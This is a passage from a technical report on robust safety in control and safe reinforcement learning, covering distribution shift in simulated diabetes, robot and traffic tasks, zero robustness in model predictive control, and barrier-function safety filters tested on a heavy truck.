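Observation errors leave the controlled system unchanged, but in practice that system often differs from the one used in training, without anyone choosing the difference to cause harm. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests this with simulated diabetes patients who respond differently to insulin and food. The policies recommend insulin doses and meals to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

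Eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms were used to train policies for three kinds of diabetes treatment and three age groups. Each policy was trained on a single patient in one-day episodes, then tested on nine other patients over seven days.

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients (glucose in range at least 80% of the time and a risk index below 5) but missed both on the new patients. Their time in range fell from 83–89% to 74–78%. For PPO-Lag, time outside the range rose from about 25 hours a week to 42. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, had already failed in training, with glucose in range only 37% of the time.

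The test changed both the patient and the episode length, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from each. Differences between patients also may not be small. The outcome measures are closer to physical harm than a count of steps, although time in range counts a glucose level of 69 the same as a dangerous 40. The risk index, which penalises low glucose more heavily, rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6.

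Kwon and colleagues then added a safety filter. It forecasts the patient's glucose for each candidate action and discourages actions whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL, leaving a margin of 10 mg/dL above the lower limit. For type 2 patients with an insulin pump, the filter raised PPO-Lag's time in range by 14 percentage points, to 93%. The gain was 8 points for type 1 patients and 4 points for type 2 patients without a pump, whose glucose also became more variable.

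A simpler filter with fixed rules often made matters worse because its recovery rule caused violations to recur. It responded to high glucose with a large dose of insulin, which could push glucose too low. That triggered a recommendation to eat, which raised glucose again.

The forecasting filter also performed poorly near the limit. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, small amounts of noise made it repeatedly recommend unnecessary corrections, so Kwon and colleagues switched off its forecasts in that range and left control to the original policy. Below 60, a fixed emergency rule blocks insulin and gives the patient carbohydrates. The forecasts therefore help only before glucose gets close to the limit.

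### Different physics

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) examined whether it helps a controller to know exactly how the system has changed. They trained two simulated robots on four navigation tasks, with the safety cost limit set to zero. At the start of each episode, they multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7.

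For one of the robots, the aggregate cost across six algorithms rose from 18.0 under fixed physics to 38.4 when the physics varied between episodes, and the aggregate return fell from 25.9 to 16.5. The policies trained under varying physics did worse even though they received each episode's factors as input, because a single policy still had to learn a safe response to every combination.

The paper's own method infers the physics from the robot's recent motion instead of receiving the factors, and uses the result in a safety filter. The filter samples several candidate actions, predicts the next state for each and subtracts a margin based on recent prediction errors. The method also penalises risky actions during training.

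The method's benefits were uneven. With PPO-Lag as the base algorithm, it reduced the share of steps in violation on one circle task from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%, depending on how many actions the filter sampled. On a task where a car must reach a goal, the share rose slightly, from 3.4% to as much as 3.8%. None of the averages met the limit of zero. Kwon and colleagues attribute some of the inconsistency to large prediction errors, which can make the filter choose the wrong action. When they tested with factors outside the training range and added hazards on most tasks, the method still balanced return and safety better than the algorithms they compared it with.

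Their theorem identifies a more basic obstacle. It bounds the long-run share of steps in violation by

δ + e(1 − δ),

where δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin and e is the share of steps at which no action passes the filter's check. They set δ to 2%. If no action passes on 10% of steps, the bound is 11.8%, most of which has nothing to do with the quality of the predictions on the other steps. The filter can only choose among the actions available, so the system also has to stay out of states where none of them is safe.

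### Changing traffic

In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) changed the surroundings rather than the machine, using a simulated motorway merge in which traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise could change between episodes. The experiments varied how often these conditions changed and used two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, with three random seeds each.

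Without a safety constraint, DQN's collision rate rose from 5.6% when conditions never changed to 19.1% when they had a 50% chance of changing before each episode. PPO's rose from 5.4% to 16.6%.

Tomashevskiy then compared several constraints on the distance to other vehicles, in conditions that had a 30% chance of changing before each episode:

| Constraint | Collision rate | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
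| None | 17.5% | 19.4 |
| Fixed | 6.7% | 27.5 |
| Adapted to current conditions | 2.7% | 16.3 |
| Adapted to forecast conditions | 2.0% | 15.8 |
| Forecast, with a calibrated allowance for forecast error | 0.2% | 13.8 |

The fixed constraint kept the car furthest from other vehicles but allowed far more collisions than the adaptive ones. The full method had the fewest collisions and the highest reward, even though its minimum distance was the smallest. Extra distance doesn't help much if the car keeps it at the wrong moments, and a constraint that reflects the traffic can permit a close pass when that is safe.

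The comparison includes no result for the fixed constraint in unchanging traffic, so it does not show how many of that constraint's collisions were due to changes in traffic. The full method also reduced collisions on road layouts outside the main benchmark, from 6.2% to 0.5% at an intersection and from 7.9% to 0.4% on a racetrack, averaged over all rates of change.

### From simulation to hardware

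A policy trained in simulation faces many of these disturbances at once when it first runs on a real machine, because the sensors are noisy, the actuators are imprecise and the simulation's model is wrong in places. *SPiDR* (2025) presents a training method with formal safety guarantees for the transfer from simulation to real machines. On two physical robots, policies trained only in simulation met their safety constraints and were substantially safer than policies from the other methods compared. Model error on real hardware therefore need not lead to violations if training accounts for it.

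## Why a guarantee can fail under an arbitrarily small disturbance

Suppose a machine stands still at position 0 and the unsafe region begins 1 metre away. Its model is dx/dt = 0, so its position never changes and the machine is provably safe. If it instead drifts towards the unsafe region at a constant e metres per second, its position after t seconds is et, and it reaches the region after 1/e seconds. A drift of a tenth of a millimetre per second takes a little under three hours. A smaller drift takes longer, but the machine still reaches the unsafe region.

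The proof is correct for the model, but its conclusion fails for every drift above zero. Proofs based on invariant sets cover unlimited time, and an uncorrected drift will eventually cross any distance. If each run instead lasted an hour and the machine then returned to 0, any drift below about 0.28 millimetres per second would be harmless.

### Robust safety and the robustness margin

Maghenem, Ghanbarpour and Saoud (2022), in *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions*, define the missing property. They describe the controlled system in continuous time by dx/dt = F(x), together with a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. The system is safe if no run from a starting state ever reaches an unsafe one. It is robustly safe if it also stays safe under

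dx/dt = F(x) + d, with |d| ≤ ε(x),

for every disturbance d within the bound, where ε is some continuous function that is positive at every state. This function is the robustness margin. It measures the size of a disturbance, whereas a margin in the ordinary sense is a distance from a limit.

If a constant ε works, the system is uniformly robustly safe. Robust safety and uniform robust safety can differ when the safe region is unbounded. For example, a vehicle might drive down an endless corridor while the force that returns it to the middle fades with the distance travelled. The vehicle then tolerates some disturbance at every point, but no single ε works for the whole corridor. Maghenem and colleagues prove that the difference disappears if the region outside the unsafe set is bounded. Either way, the definition only requires that a margin exists, so a system that tolerates a disturbance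 of only a billionth of a metre per second is still robustly safe.

Their own example of a safe system without a margin has two states:

dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = −x₁.

With the controller u = x₂, the state moves in a circle around the origin. Runs can start anywhere in the disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, and every state outside the disc is unsafe. Without a disturbance, no run leaves the disc. A constant push ε in the x₁ direction moves the centre of the circles to (0, −ε), so a run that starts at (0, 1) passes through (0, −1 − 2ε), which is outside the disc for any positive ε.

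The guarantee can fail even without an outside force, because a digital controller measures the state every T seconds and holds its action constant in between. Maghenem and colleagues calculate that, starting from (0, 1), the squared distance from the origin after t seconds of the first interval is 1 + t⁴/4. With T = 0.1, the state ends that interval only about 0.001% outside the disc, but the errors accumulate and the distance from the origin doubles about every 28 seconds. Faster sampling slows this growth but does not stop it.

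In this example the state moves along the boundary of the safe set, and nothing pushes it back inside. Maghenem and colleagues prove that strictly inward motion at every boundary point, which they express with barrier functions, is enough for robust safety. Maghenem and Ghanbarpour (2022) prove a converse in *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions*. If the dynamics are continuous and the starting and unsafe sets do not touch, every robustly safe system has a set around its starting states with strictly inward motion on the boundary.

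The example is easy to repair by changing both the controller and the safe set. With u = x₂ − x₁ and the ellipse x₁² + x₂² − x₁x₂ ≤ 1 as the safe set, the left-hand side of the inequality falls at a rate of 1 per second on the boundary, so the system tolerates a push of up to about 0.4 in any direction. Changing only the controller would not have been enough, because tolerance depends on both the controller and the set. With the original disc as the safe set, the state still moves exactly along the boundary at (0, 1), so any outward push there takes it across.

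A system can also tolerate large forces but no sensor error. Maghenem and Karaki (2022), in *On a Strong Robust-Safety Notion for Differential Inclusions*, give a one-dimensional example in which the safe set runs from −2 to 0. The velocity is 2 to the left of 0 and −1 to the right of it. A force that changes the velocity by up to 1 cannot push the state past 0, because the velocity to the right of 0 would still be at most 0. But if the state is at 0 and the sensor reads slightly too low, the controller applies a velocity of 2 and the state leaves the safe set. This can happen only because the velocity jumps at 0. They prove that if the controlled dynamics are continuous, a robustly safe system also tolerates some sensor error.

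### A gust at the edge of the feasible set

In the earlier example, a car that starts 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and brakes fully at 5 m/s² stops exactly at the wall. Because it has no spare distance, it moves along the boundary of the feasible set even under full braking, so it has the same weakness as the rotating state.

A gust from behind raises the speed from 10 to 10.2 m/s. The stopping distance becomes 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.4 metres, but only 10 metres are available. Even full braking therefore ends in an impact at √(10.2² − 2 × 5 × 10) ≈ 2 m/s, about ten times the speed the gust added.

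The amplification comes from a square root. Braking over a fixed distance removes a fixed amount of squared speed, here 100. A gust that raises the speed from v to v + δ adds 2vδ + δ² to the squared speed, and all of this surplus remains at the wall. The impact speed is therefore √(2vδ + δ²), or about √(2vδ) when δ is small.

| Speed added by the gust | Extra stopping distance | Impact speed | Impact speed ÷ added speed |
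|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 40 cm | 2.0 m/s | 10 |
| 0.02 m/s | 4 cm | 0.63 m/s | 32 |
| 0.002 m/s | 4 mm | 0.20 m/s | 100 |

Making the gust a hundred times weaker reduces the impact speed only tenfold, but it reduces the impact energy a hundredfold, because energy is proportional to the square of the speed. Very small gusts therefore do little damage, although every one breaks the guarantee of no contact.

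Once the gust has passed, the car is outside the feasible set, so no controller can prevent the impact. The car could have stopped in time despite the gust if it had started braking 40 centimetres earlier. At 20 m/s, it would have had to start about 80 centimetres earlier, because the extra stopping distance is roughly vδ/a, where a is the deceleration.

### How model predictive control can lose its stability

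Model predictive control (MPC) seems better placed to cope with disturbances, because it makes a new plan at every step. It uses a model to choose the next N actions, applies the first and then plans again from the next measurement. N is the horizon. Each plan minimises

V = ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + Vf(x(N)),

where the stage cost ℓ grows with the distance from a target state and the terminal cost Vf accounts for what happens after the plan ends. The plan must respect the limits on the actions and any constraints on the state. Often it must also satisfy a terminal constraint, which requires the last planned state to lie in a given set around the target.

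Designers want such a controller to be stable, which means that the state converges to the target and a small initial offset causes only a small excursion. A controller can satisfy its constraints without being stable, as when a robot stays forever in front of an obstacle. It can also be stable but violate its constraints, as when the robot reaches its target by driving through the obstacle.

Rawlings (2022), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, sets out the standard proof of stability for the undisturbed system:

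1. Take the optimal plan at the current state and apply its first action.
2. Reuse the remaining actions as a plan for the next state, and add one final action that keeps the end of the plan in the terminal set.
3. The reused plan costs less than the original by at least the stage cost of the step just taken.
4. The new optimal plan costs no more than the reused one, so the optimal cost keeps falling until the state reaches the target.

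A disturbance makes the next state differ slightly from the predicted one. If the optimal cost is a continuous function of the state, a small enough disturbance changes the cost only slightly, and it still falls. But if the optimal cost is discontinuous, even a tiny disturbance can cancel the whole decrease.

Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2003), in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*, showed that a guarantee can fail this way with state constraints, and with terminal constraints combined with a short horizon. In their examples, arbitrarily small disturbances keep the state far from its target, even though the state stays strictly inside the region where the controller's optimisation has a solution.

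A small system with a terminal constraint and a horizon of two steps shows how:

x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) × (1 − u(k)), x₂(k+1) = |x(k)| × u(k), with u between 0 and 1.

Here |x| is the distance from the target (0, 0). The stage cost is |x|², and each plan must end exactly at the target.

If x₁ is not zero, only one plan satisfies the terminal constraint. Its first action, u = 1, moves the state to (0, |x|), and its second, u = 0, moves it to the target. If x₁ is zero, the optimal plan applies u = 0 and reaches the target in one step. Without disturbances, the controller therefore reaches the target from any state in at most two steps.

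Suppose a disturbance adds 0.001 to x₁ at every step, and the state starts at (0.001, 1). The controller applies u = 1 to reach the line x₁ = 0, from which one more step would finish the task. The disturbance puts x₁ back at 0.001, so the controller applies u = 1 again, and the cycle repeats forever. After k steps, x₂² = 1 + k/1,000,000. The state never gets closer to the target than where it started, and after a million steps it is about 1.41 away. With a smaller disturbance, the state still drifts outward, but more slowly. A sensor error that makes x₁ look non-zero when it is zero keeps the state at a constant distance from the target.

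The optimal cost is |x|² on the line x₁ = 0 and 2|x|² everywhere else. The stability proof relies on the first action bringing the state onto the line, which halves the cost. Any disturbance in x₁, however small, then moves the state off the line and doubles the cost.

The disturbance destroys stability without violating any constraint, because this system has no state constraints and its actions stay within their limits. The loss of stability can still lead to a violation later. For example, if the system also had to keep x₂ below 1.1, the controller would have no valid plan after about 210,000 steps.

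The fragility comes from requiring every plan to end exactly at a single point, not from the system being hard to control. The constant action u = 1/2 shortens the distance to the target by at least 29% at every step, and with the same disturbance it would bring the state to within about 0.0034 of the target.

### Where the jumps come from

Grimm and colleagues point out that zero robustness can occur only if both the optimal cost and the control law are discontinuous somewhere inside the region where the optimisation has a solution.

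Rawlings distinguishes jumps in the best action alone from jumps in the optimal cost. If the cost has two separate minima, a small change in the state can change which one is lower. The best action then jumps, but the optimal cost does not, because the two minima are equal at the switch. If the underlying cost is smooth, the optimal cost can jump only where the set of allowed actions changes abruptly. In one of his examples, an action of 0 is available when x is zero or less, but only actions between 1 and 3 are available when x is positive. With a cost of u², where u is the action, the optimal cost would jump from 0 to 1. The two-state system behaves in the same way, because its first action can take any value when x₁ = 0 but must equal 1 otherwise.

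Obstacles are a common source of jumps. A robot heading for a pillar can pass on the left or right, and near the middle a small sensor error can reverse the choice. Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues observe in *Hybrid MPC* that the tolerance to measurement noise in obstacle avoidance necessarily vanishes as the time between measurements shrinks. Suppose the robot moves sideways from the middle at 0.5 m/s. If it plans every 0.1 seconds, it is 5 centimetres from the middle when it plans again, and a millimetre error does not change its decision. If it plans every millisecond, it has moved only half a millimetre, and the same error can reverse its decision.

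Teel writes in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* that discontinuous feedback is not necessarily harmful, and that some problems with state constraints can be reformulated so that their stability is robust.

### When predictive control is inherently robust

The examples of zero robustness are all nonlinear. Grimm and colleagues state that zero robustness does not occur for linear systems with convex constraint sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Their statement covers the widely used linear-quadratic form of MPC, which has a linear model, a quadratic cost and flat-sided constraint sets.

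Rawlings gives the simple example x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), with u between −1 and 1, a quadratic cost and a horizon of two steps. The optimal action is −0.6x, clipped to the limits on u, so it changes continuously with x. If the disturbance is at most 0.03 per step, the state eventually stays within 0.05 of the target.

This exemption applies only to stability. The earlier one-state system with the limit x ≤ 1 is also linear with a convex constraint. Its state stayed close to the target, but it violated the limit on half of all steps because the target was the limit itself.

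*Robust stabilization of discrete-time nonlinear systems by certainty equivalence output feedback*, by Messina, Tuna and Teel, shows that if a nonlinear system is continuous and its control law is bounded on every bounded region, stability is robust exactly when a continuous Lyapunov function exists. A Lyapunov function is a measure of distance from the target that falls at every step. The optimal cost is one candidate, but if it is discontinuous, another Lyapunov function may still be continuous. The paper also shows that a certain class of MPC designs is robustly stable if the horizon is long enough.

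*On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) proves robust stability without assuming that the optimal cost is continuous. The proof uses the fact that the cost of a fixed sequence of actions changes continuously with the starting state, even where the optimal cost jumps. If the old plan is still valid after a small disturbance, its cost is only slightly higher than predicted. The solver then only has to find a plan that costs no more than the old one, even if that plan isn't optimal.

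The old plan remains valid after a small disturbance because the terminal set has some width, and the last action added to the plan moves the plan's end from the set's boundary into its interior. In the two-state system, however, the terminal set is a single point, so the old plan misses it after any disturbance in x₁. A small disc around the target, with a terminal cost of 2|x|², would satisfy the conditions of the theorem as Rawlings presents it.

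Allan and colleagues give an example of a system that is robustly stable even though its optimal action and optimal cost make a very large jump. The state must end within 0.5 of zero, and it gets there without any control action from some starting points but not from others. At x ≈ 0.655, the optimal action jumps from 0 to about 0.86 and the optimal cost from about 3 to about 23, because the controller has to push the state out to about 3.4 before it can fall back towards zero.

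However, Allan and colleagues' theorem excludes hard state constraints. A disturbed plan may pass through an obstacle that the original plan narrowly avoided, and a valid plan may no longer exist. They therefore replace hard state constraints with penalties, so that the controller still has an action to apply when it cannot avoid a violation. They note that if even a small violation is unacceptable, both formulations need a failsafe routine to take over.

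In *Reformulating Nonrobust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Griffith and Biegler (2015) softened the hard inequality constraints in three examples from *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004). All three became robustly stable, so the fragility in these examples came from how the optimisation problem was formulated. The result concerns convergence to the target, not the prevention of constraint violations.

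Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, go further with a system whose optimal cost jumps arbitrarily close to the target:

x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + u(k), x₂(k+1) = x₂(k) + u(k)³.

No continuous control law can stabilise this system. The action must be negative when both states are positive, and positive when both are negative. A continuous law would therefore equal zero somewhere in between, and the system would stay at that point for ever.

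With a horizon of three steps and a terminal constraint at the target, MPC stabilises the system. Allan and Rawlings prove that this stability is robust, even though the optimal cost jumps along the curve x₂ = x₁³/9. After one action, the undisturbed state is always in the set of states that can reach the target in two steps, and that set does not touch the curve. The gap between the set and the curve is too wide for a small disturbance to cross far from the target, and the jump is too small to matter close to the target.

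A controller that uses learning can also be inherently robust. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (2011) studies MPC with a learned correction to a linear model. The optimal cost remains continuous even when the correction is nonlinear, because the active constraints stay linear. Under further conditions, the controller is robustly stable if the correction is continuous and small enough.

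### Neural networks that imitate a predictive controller

An MPC controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, which can be too slow for a fast machine, so designers sometimes train a neural network to copy the controller's actions. Suppose that the network receives only the current state and that its output changes continuously with its input, as in most networks that output an action directly.

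When a neural network is trained to imitate a controller, its imitation error acts as a disturbance. If the original controller tolerates disturbances up to some size δ, and the error never moves the next state by more than δ, the network inherits the original's stability. If the original has zero robustness, its guarantee does not transfer to the network unless the imitation error is exactly zero. Even a positive δ is hard to use in practice, because the theorems show that it exists without giving a useful value. Training also usually minimises the average error, whereas the guarantee requires a bound at every state.

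The network may nevertheless work better than the controller it copies. Suppose that in the two-state system it smooths the jump, so that its action rises steadily from 0 on the line x₁ = 0 to 1 at a distance of 0.1 from that line. Under the disturbance of 0.001 that made the original controller fail, the state now settles about 0.01 from the target. But if the network copies the jump more precisely, so that its action rises over a distance of only 0.0001, it also fails under that disturbance. A continuous network that stabilises the undisturbed system always tolerates some disturbance, but the amount may be too small to be useful.

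Smoothing can also be harmful. If the original controller passes a pillar on the left or the right, a network that averages the two actions may steer straight into the pillar. Stabilising Allan and Rawlings's system requires a jump in the controller's output, which smoothing removes, so no continuous network can stabilise it, however large the network or its training set. A design that can switch abruptly, for instance between two networks, avoids this limitation.

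A continuous controller can still violate a safety constraint under an arbitrarily small disturbance. In the rotating-state example, the controller was smooth, yet any constant push drove the state out of the disc. Similarly, if a network learns from a controller that brakes at the last possible moment, even a perfect copy will let the vehicle hit the wall after the slightest gust toward it.

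## Barrier functions and how far a disturbance pushes the state past the limit

The rotating state and the braking car were fragile because they moved exactly along the boundary of their safe sets. A barrier function can slow the state before it reaches the boundary and bring it back if a disturbance pushes it across.

### The barrier condition and the one-step filter

A barrier function h gives every state a number that is positive inside the chosen set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The barrier condition limits how fast this number may fall:

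dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The designer chooses the rate α > 0, which has units of 1/s and is unrelated to the weights called α in earlier sections. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly, but it must not fall on the boundary and must rise outside the set. A state that starts inside stays inside, because h never drops below h(0)e^(−αt).

Suppose a robot starts 1 metre from a wall and its action u is its speed towards the wall. If x is the distance it has covered and h = 1 − x, the condition becomes u ≤ α(1 − x). With α = 1 per second, the robot may move at up to 0.5 m/s half a metre from the wall and up to 0.1 m/s 10 centimetres away.

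For most machines, the rate of h has the form

dh/dt = p(x) + q(x)u,

where p is the rate when the action is zero and q measures how strongly the action changes it. A one-step filter uses the barrier condition as its check. If the policy's proposed action uπ fails, the filter applies the closest action that passes:

u = uπ − q × (p + quπ + αh)/|q|².

The correction is just large enough for the condition to hold with equality. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) prove in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* that the filtered controller is continuous if the original one is. The filter therefore doesn't add the kind of jumps that can destroy the stability of predictive control.

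The function h has to suit the machine. For the braking car, the distance s to the wall does not work, because braking changes the speed at once but the distance only later, so q is zero. The spare distance h = s − v²/(2a) does work. If the car brakes with deceleration b, then

dh/dt = −v(1 − b/a), so the condition is b ≥ a(1 − αh/v).

At 10 m/s, with a = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the filter requires no braking while the spare distance is 10 metres or more. It requires half braking at 5 metres and full braking at zero.

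Alan and colleagues give a similar example with an inverted pendulum. An ellipse aligned with the axes of angle and angular velocity is not a valid safe set, because no torque can immediately change h when the pendulum is momentarily still at the largest allowed angle. Tilting the ellipse solves the problem, as it did for the rotating state.

### A bound on the violation

If a policy keeps pushing outward, the filter intervenes constantly and the barrier condition holds with equality. On the boundary, h then stays constant, so a small disturbance can push the state outside, though the condition still limits how far it can go.

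Suppose a disturbance lowers the rate of h by at most δ, so that

dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ.

Define z = h + δ/α. Adding a constant does not change the rate, so dz/dt ≥ −αz, which is the barrier condition for z. If z starts at zero or above, it stays there, and therefore

h ≥ −δ/α.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, define a set as input-to-state safe if a somewhat larger set is invariant under the disturbance and shrinks back to the original as the disturbance goes to zero.

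The robot can reach this bound. If its policy always pushes towards the wall and a drift adds 0.1 m/s, the filter and the drift balance at x = 1.1, 10 centimetres past the limit. With α = 10 the overshoot is 1 centimetre, but the filter lets the robot approach ten times as fast from the same distance.

With this filter and α = 1, the last section's drift of a tenth of a millimetre per second would carry a machine at most a tenth of a millimetre past the limit, however long the drift lasted. That still violates a hard constraint, but the size of the violation is now proportional to the disturbance.

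*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, by Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), explains why the state does not move further past the limit. Outside the set, −h behaves like a Lyapunov function, so the state is drawn back towards the set. If the disturbance fades to zero at the boundary, the original set stays invariant. If it persists, the state converges to a larger set whose size depends on the disturbance.

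### A stronger condition for disturbances in the action

The bound −δ/α is useful only if δ exists. A disturbance d in the action changes the rate of h by qd, and q can grow without limit. Kolathaya and Ames illustrate this with the system

dx/dt = −x + x²u, subject to x ≤ 2.

With u = 0 and h = 2 − x, the barrier condition holds for α = 1. But if a constant disturbance of 1 enters through the action and the state starts at x = 2, x grows to infinity in about 0.69 units of time.

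Their remedy is to add a term that grows with q. In the notation of Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), from *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, the stronger condition is

p + qu ≥ −αh + |q|²/ε,

where the designer chooses ε > 0. From here on, δ is the largest size of the disturbance in the action rather than the loss in the rate of h. The bound follows in four steps:

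1. The disturbance lowers the rate of h by at most |q|δ, so dh/dt ≥ −αh + |q|²/ε − |q|δ.
2. Completing the square gives |q|²/ε − |q|δ = (|q|/√ε − √ε δ/2)² − εδ²/4.
3. The square is never negative, so dh/dt ≥ −αh − εδ²/4.
4. This is the earlier inequality with εδ²/4 as the loss in the rate, so h ≥ −εδ²/(4α).

The bound no longer depends on q. Kolathaya and Ames multiply the added term by their parameter instead of dividing by it, so in their notation a larger value gives a smaller violation. In their example, with ε = 1 and a disturbance of 1, the bound guarantees that x stays below 2.25, but x never passes 2 because the stronger action pushes it back at a rate of 14 at x = 2.

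The added term also creates a margin. For the robot, q is −1 and the condition becomes u ≤ αh − 1/ε. With α = 1 and ε = 5, the undisturbed robot stops 20 centimetres before the limit. With the drift of 0.1 m/s, it stops 10 centimetres before the limit, although the general bound guarantees only that it goes no more than 1.25 centimetres past the limit.

A smaller ε therefore gives more safety at the cost of performance. Alan and colleagues reduce this cost by letting ε vary with the state:

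ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh), with λ ≥ 0.

The added term is strong near the limit, where ε is small, and fades far inside the set. Other designs estimate the disturbance during operation or require the condition to hold for the worst disturbance in W. This filter needs a disturbance bound only to calculate the guarantee, not to compute its action.

They tested the idea in a detailed truck simulation in which the vehicle ahead braked from 15 m/s to a stop. The ordinary barrier controller avoided a crash but violated the required following distance. A constant ε of 1.5 prevented the violation but, even at constant speed, made the truck leave a large gap that other drivers would probably fill. The varying ε prevented the violation without the large gap.

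### Why a slower approach does not replace a margin

Digital controllers act in steps, so they need a discrete version of the barrier condition:

h(k+1) ≥ (1 − s)h(k).

Here s, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of h that may disappear in one step. A small s makes the state approach the limit slowly, which looks cautious. To see what it does under a disturbance, suppose the policy always pushes outward as far as the filter allows, and the disturbance then subtracts w(k):

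h(k+1) = (1 − s)h(k) − w(k).

If w is always δ, h settles where h = (1 − s)h − δ, which gives h = −δ/s. If w is independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, h eventually fluctuates around zero with standard deviation σ/√(s(2 − s)).

| s | Where a constant δ holds h | Spread of h under noise | Share of steps outside | Average length of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
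| 1 | −δ | 1.0σ | 50% | 2 steps |
| 0.5 | −2δ | 1.2σ | 50% | 3 steps |
| 0.1 | −10δ | 2.3σ | 50% | 7 steps |

The first row is the one-state system from earlier in the report. Slowing the approach tenfold leaves the share of steps outside the limit unchanged. Violations are fewer, but they last longer and go further past the limit, because the filter also brings the state back more slowly. A constant disturbance pushes the state ten times as far past the limit.

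To reduce the share of steps that violate the constraint, the designer has to subtract a margin m from h, so that the state fluctuates around h = m instead of h = 0. Keeping violations to one step in 1,000 requires a margin of about 3.1σ with s = 1 and 7.1σ with s = 0.1, so the slower filter needs more than twice the margin.

A small s helps if the policy pushes outward only briefly. Without disturbances, h needs 22 steps to fall from 1 to below 0.1 when s is 0.1, and a single step when s is 1. The designer can also make the state approach the limit slowly from inside but return quickly from outside. Under the same noise, this reduces the share of steps spent outside the limit to below half, though not to zero.

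### A heavy truck with slow brakes

Alan and colleagues (2022) tested a barrier filter on a full-size heavy truck without a trailer. The truck had to keep a safe distance behind a car whose position, speed and acceleration it received by radio. They defined h as the actual distance minus a required distance that depends on both speeds. The required distance is about 21.5 metres when both vehicles are moving at 16 m/s and 2 metres when both are at rest. When h is negative, the truck is too close to the car but has not necessarily hit it.

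The filter was applied to a hand-designed cruise controller, not a learned one, but the filter's calculation is the same for either. The cruise controller's target distance at 16 m/s was 25 metres, so the truck normally had about 3.5 metres to spare. To make the test repeatable, the truck responded to a recording of a car braking hard, while a real car drove in the next lane for illustration.

In simulation without disturbances, the cruise controller violated the required distance on its own but not with the filter. On the real truck, it consistently violated the required distance even with the filter. The model assumed that the truck achieved the commanded acceleration immediately, but the real truck responded late, and its actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by up to about 4 m/s². When Alan and colleagues added the recorded difference to their simulation, the simulation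 reproduced the failure. In the journal version, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) attribute the delay to brake dynamics.

They kept the simple model, treated the delay as a disturbance of at most 4.5 m/s², and added the term with the varying ε. The table gives results for nine settings, with three runs each. The extra following distance is the distance beyond 25 metres that the truck kept while driving at a steady 16 m/s.

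| ε₀ | λ | Extra following distance (m) | Lowest measured h (m) | Guaranteed lowest h (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 25.4 | 22.1 | −40.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.2 | 3.0 | −151.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 0.35 | −4.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.7 | 1.0 | −202.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 4.3 | 0.8 | −7.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.5 | −0.45 | −253.1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3.1 | −0.9 | −7.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 2.2 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | −1.3 | −3.8 |

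All five settings that added at least 4.3 metres of extra distance kept h positive, and none of the four that added less did. The added term also makes the truck brake harder, so the experiment does not show that the distance alone would have been enough.

The guarantee is a much poorer guide to the measured violation. The setting with the strongest guarantee had the deepest measured violation, while a setting whose guarantee allowed h to fall to −151.9 metres stayed safe. Even the strongest guarantee does not rule out a collision, because it allows h to fall to −3.8 metres, and at that value two vehicles at rest would overlap by 1.8 metres.

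The varying ε gave a much better guarantee for the same loss of performance. Two settings added 4.7 metres each, but the one with the varying ε guaranteed −4.4 metres and the other −202.5 metres. Both guarantees depend on the limit of 4.5 m/s², which came from measurements on this truck and could change with a loaded trailer or a wet road.

### A filter built from an invariant set

Finding a suitable barrier function h can be hard for a machine with many constraints. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, derive h from a control-invariant set, for which good algorithms already exist. Their method applies to linear models with convex constraints.

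For each state x, let γ(x) be the smallest factor by which we can scale the set about the origin so that it contains x. The barrier function is h(x) = 1 − γ(x). It equals 1 at the origin, 0.5 halfway to the boundary and −0.1 at a point 10% beyond the boundary.

Because the model is linear, if an action keeps a state inside the set, half that action keeps half that state inside a half-size copy of the set. So from any state inside the set, some allowed action keeps h from falling. The filter picks, from the actions that satisfy h(k+1) ≥ (1 − s)h(k), the one closest to the policy's proposal. With s = 1 it intervenes only to stop the state from leaving the set, and with a smaller s it intervenes earlier and more gently.

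Outside the set, the same scaling argument could require actions beyond the hardware's limits. To make recovery possible, Wabersich and colleagues first compute a larger set that the machine can stay in despite an artificial disturbance. They use a scaled-down copy of it as the filter's set. If the copy is not too small, then from any state in the larger set, some allowed action takes the machine into the copy in one step. They prove that the filter then brings the state back to the copy over time.

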